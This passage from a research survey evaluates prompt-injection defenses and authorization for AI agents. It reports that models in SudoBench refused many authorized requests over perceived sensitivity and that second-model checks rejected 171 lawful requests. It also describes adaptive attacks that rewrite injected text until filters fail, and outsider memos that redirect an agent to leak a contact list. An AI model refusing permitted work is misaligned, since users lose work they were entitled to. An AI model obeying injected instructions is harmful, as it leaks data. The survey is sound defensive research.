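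A fixed attack uses the same text against every defense, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing what works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using ten defenses. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28.0 percent of the adaptive ones succeeded. DRIFT and Progent limit which calls may run. The success rate against DRIFT rose from 2.6 percent for fixed attacks to 6.4 percent for adaptive ones, and 7.7 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent. Limits on calls depend much less on the attacker's wording than text filters do, though a model that writes or revises the limits may still be misled.

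The attacker had six rounds to improve each adaptive attack and learned only whether it had succeeded, so someone with more time or more knowledge of the defense might do better.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user had specified. Without a defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3 percent of the time when the user had named the action and all its details, and 87.5 percent of the time when the user had left the action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a company whose agents take their work from emails should expect a higher rate than the average.

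With Progent and DRIFT, at most 11 percent of attacks succeeded on any of these types of task, partly because the two systems allowed only tools that read data for many of the open-ended requests. This restriction would also prevent the agent from making changes the user wanted.

### The same request, with and without permission

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 135 pairs of scenarios, with the same request in both scenarios of a pair. In other attack benchmarks, the attacker usually requests something different from what the user requests. In one *SudoBench* pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, and the memo asks for a client's contact list. A verified colleague wrote the memo in the first scenario, and an unverified outsider wrote it in the second. The agent passes only if it sends the list in the first and refuses in the second, so an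 agent that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

Ten models passed 5.8 percent of the pairs when they had no information about authorship or permissions, and 49.3 percent when they had both. Siu and colleagues calculated that the score would be only 62.9 percent with a perfect check that blocked every unauthorized call, because the models failed to complete the other 37 percent of authorized requests. In many of these cases, the model refused because the file seemed sensitive, for example if it contained personnel data.

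A low completion rate is not necessarily caused by the authorization check, because a model may not attempt a call that the check would allow. In SudoBench, models completed only 61.0 percent of authorized requests even when they had no information about permissions.

The pairs also roughly show what older methods can decide. In 90 of the 135 pairs, a perfect check only has to look up whether the operation is on a list of permissions, which RBAC can supply. In the other 45, the answer depends on who wrote the text that led to the call, which a list of permissions does not record. These proportions come from the benchmark's design and do not show how common each situation is in real work.

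### False denials

An authorization system can block actions that it should allow. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether each of 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests was authorized. They tried two ways of producing the answer with Qwen3.5-9B. Both blocked every forbidden request, but one allowed 71 of the lawful requests and the other only 10.

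The difference came from the format of the answers. In the worse version, the software often could not read the model's answer, and it blocked any request without a readable answer. It blocked 58 of the 80 forbidden requests for this reason and only 22 because the model had correctly denied them. Judged by attack rate alone, the two versions would have looked equally good.

Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, a relationship-based policy engine. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second model to agree eliminated the wrong approval, but the second model rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed. The engines supplied the correct answers, so an ordinary policy engine would have made no mistakes on this test.

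The harm from false denials depends on how rare unauthorized requests are. More than a third of the requests in that test were unauthorized. Suppose instead that a company handles 10,000 refund requests, of which 10 are unauthorized, and a second reviewer rejects 22 percent of the authorized ones, roughly the rate in the test. The company would block about 2,200 authorized refunds to stop at most 10 unauthorized ones.

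### Who wrote the policy?

A policy author who has seen the attacks can write rules that stop exactly those attacks. Shi and colleagues, for instance, benefited from knowing which tools to trust when they wrote rules for Progent by hand. To guard against this, *RATION* (2026), which compares a new method with 13 other defenses, divided the tasks into five groups and tested each group with policies built only from the other four.

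Small choices in test design can also affect the results. *AGENTCAP* (2026) compares its system with Progent on AgentDojo. Its developers restored two attack goals that Progent's released software leaves out, so both systems faced the same 949 attacks. They ran each condition only once, so a small difference between the systems could be due to chance. In both papers, the people who ran the comparison had also built one of the systems being compared.

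### Access that nobody used

An attack rate counts what happened during a test, which may be much less than what could have happened. Zhou and Zhang recommend counting four outcomes separately:

- attempts that the system blocked
- violations that went ahead
- permitted plans that the system wrongly rejected
- unauthorized effects that remained possible but did not occur

The passport contest, AgentDyn and AutoDojo count successful attacks, so they don't measure access that an agent has but doesn't use. For example, an agent with a broad "send mail" token may write only to the right people during a test, which would then record no violations. Sapien's tests came closer to measuring this excess access, because they searched for attacks that a policy would permit.

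Ordinary test runs also rarely include the events that cause problems with shared limits and withdrawn permissions. Zhou and Zhang suggest adding timeouts, simultaneous requests and changes to an agent's grant, then checking every recorded effect against rules written beforehand.

### Has anyone compared the three methods directly?

No published experiment appears to have tested RBAC, session-level zero trust and action-level authorization with the same agents and tasks. Most studies compare one agent defense with others, as AgentDyn and RATION do.

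*LLMAC* (2026) compares a language model that makes access decisions with rule-based systems, including RBAC and ABAC, and reports 98.5 percent accuracy for the model. The comparison scores answers to a set of access requests, not the actions of working agents. The paper attributes the rule-based systems' low scores partly to rules that depend on the time. But NIST's definition of ABAC allows such rules, so the low scores may reflect how the researchers set up those systems.

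Surapani and colleagues compare the older authorization models and argue that roles are too coarse for decisions about individual calls. They do not measure how often this coarseness causes harm.

A direct experiment would also need more than variations of request B, because the inputs each method uses would determine the result in advance. It would be more useful to measure how often agents make such requests in ordinary work and how many legitimate refunds the refund rule blocks.
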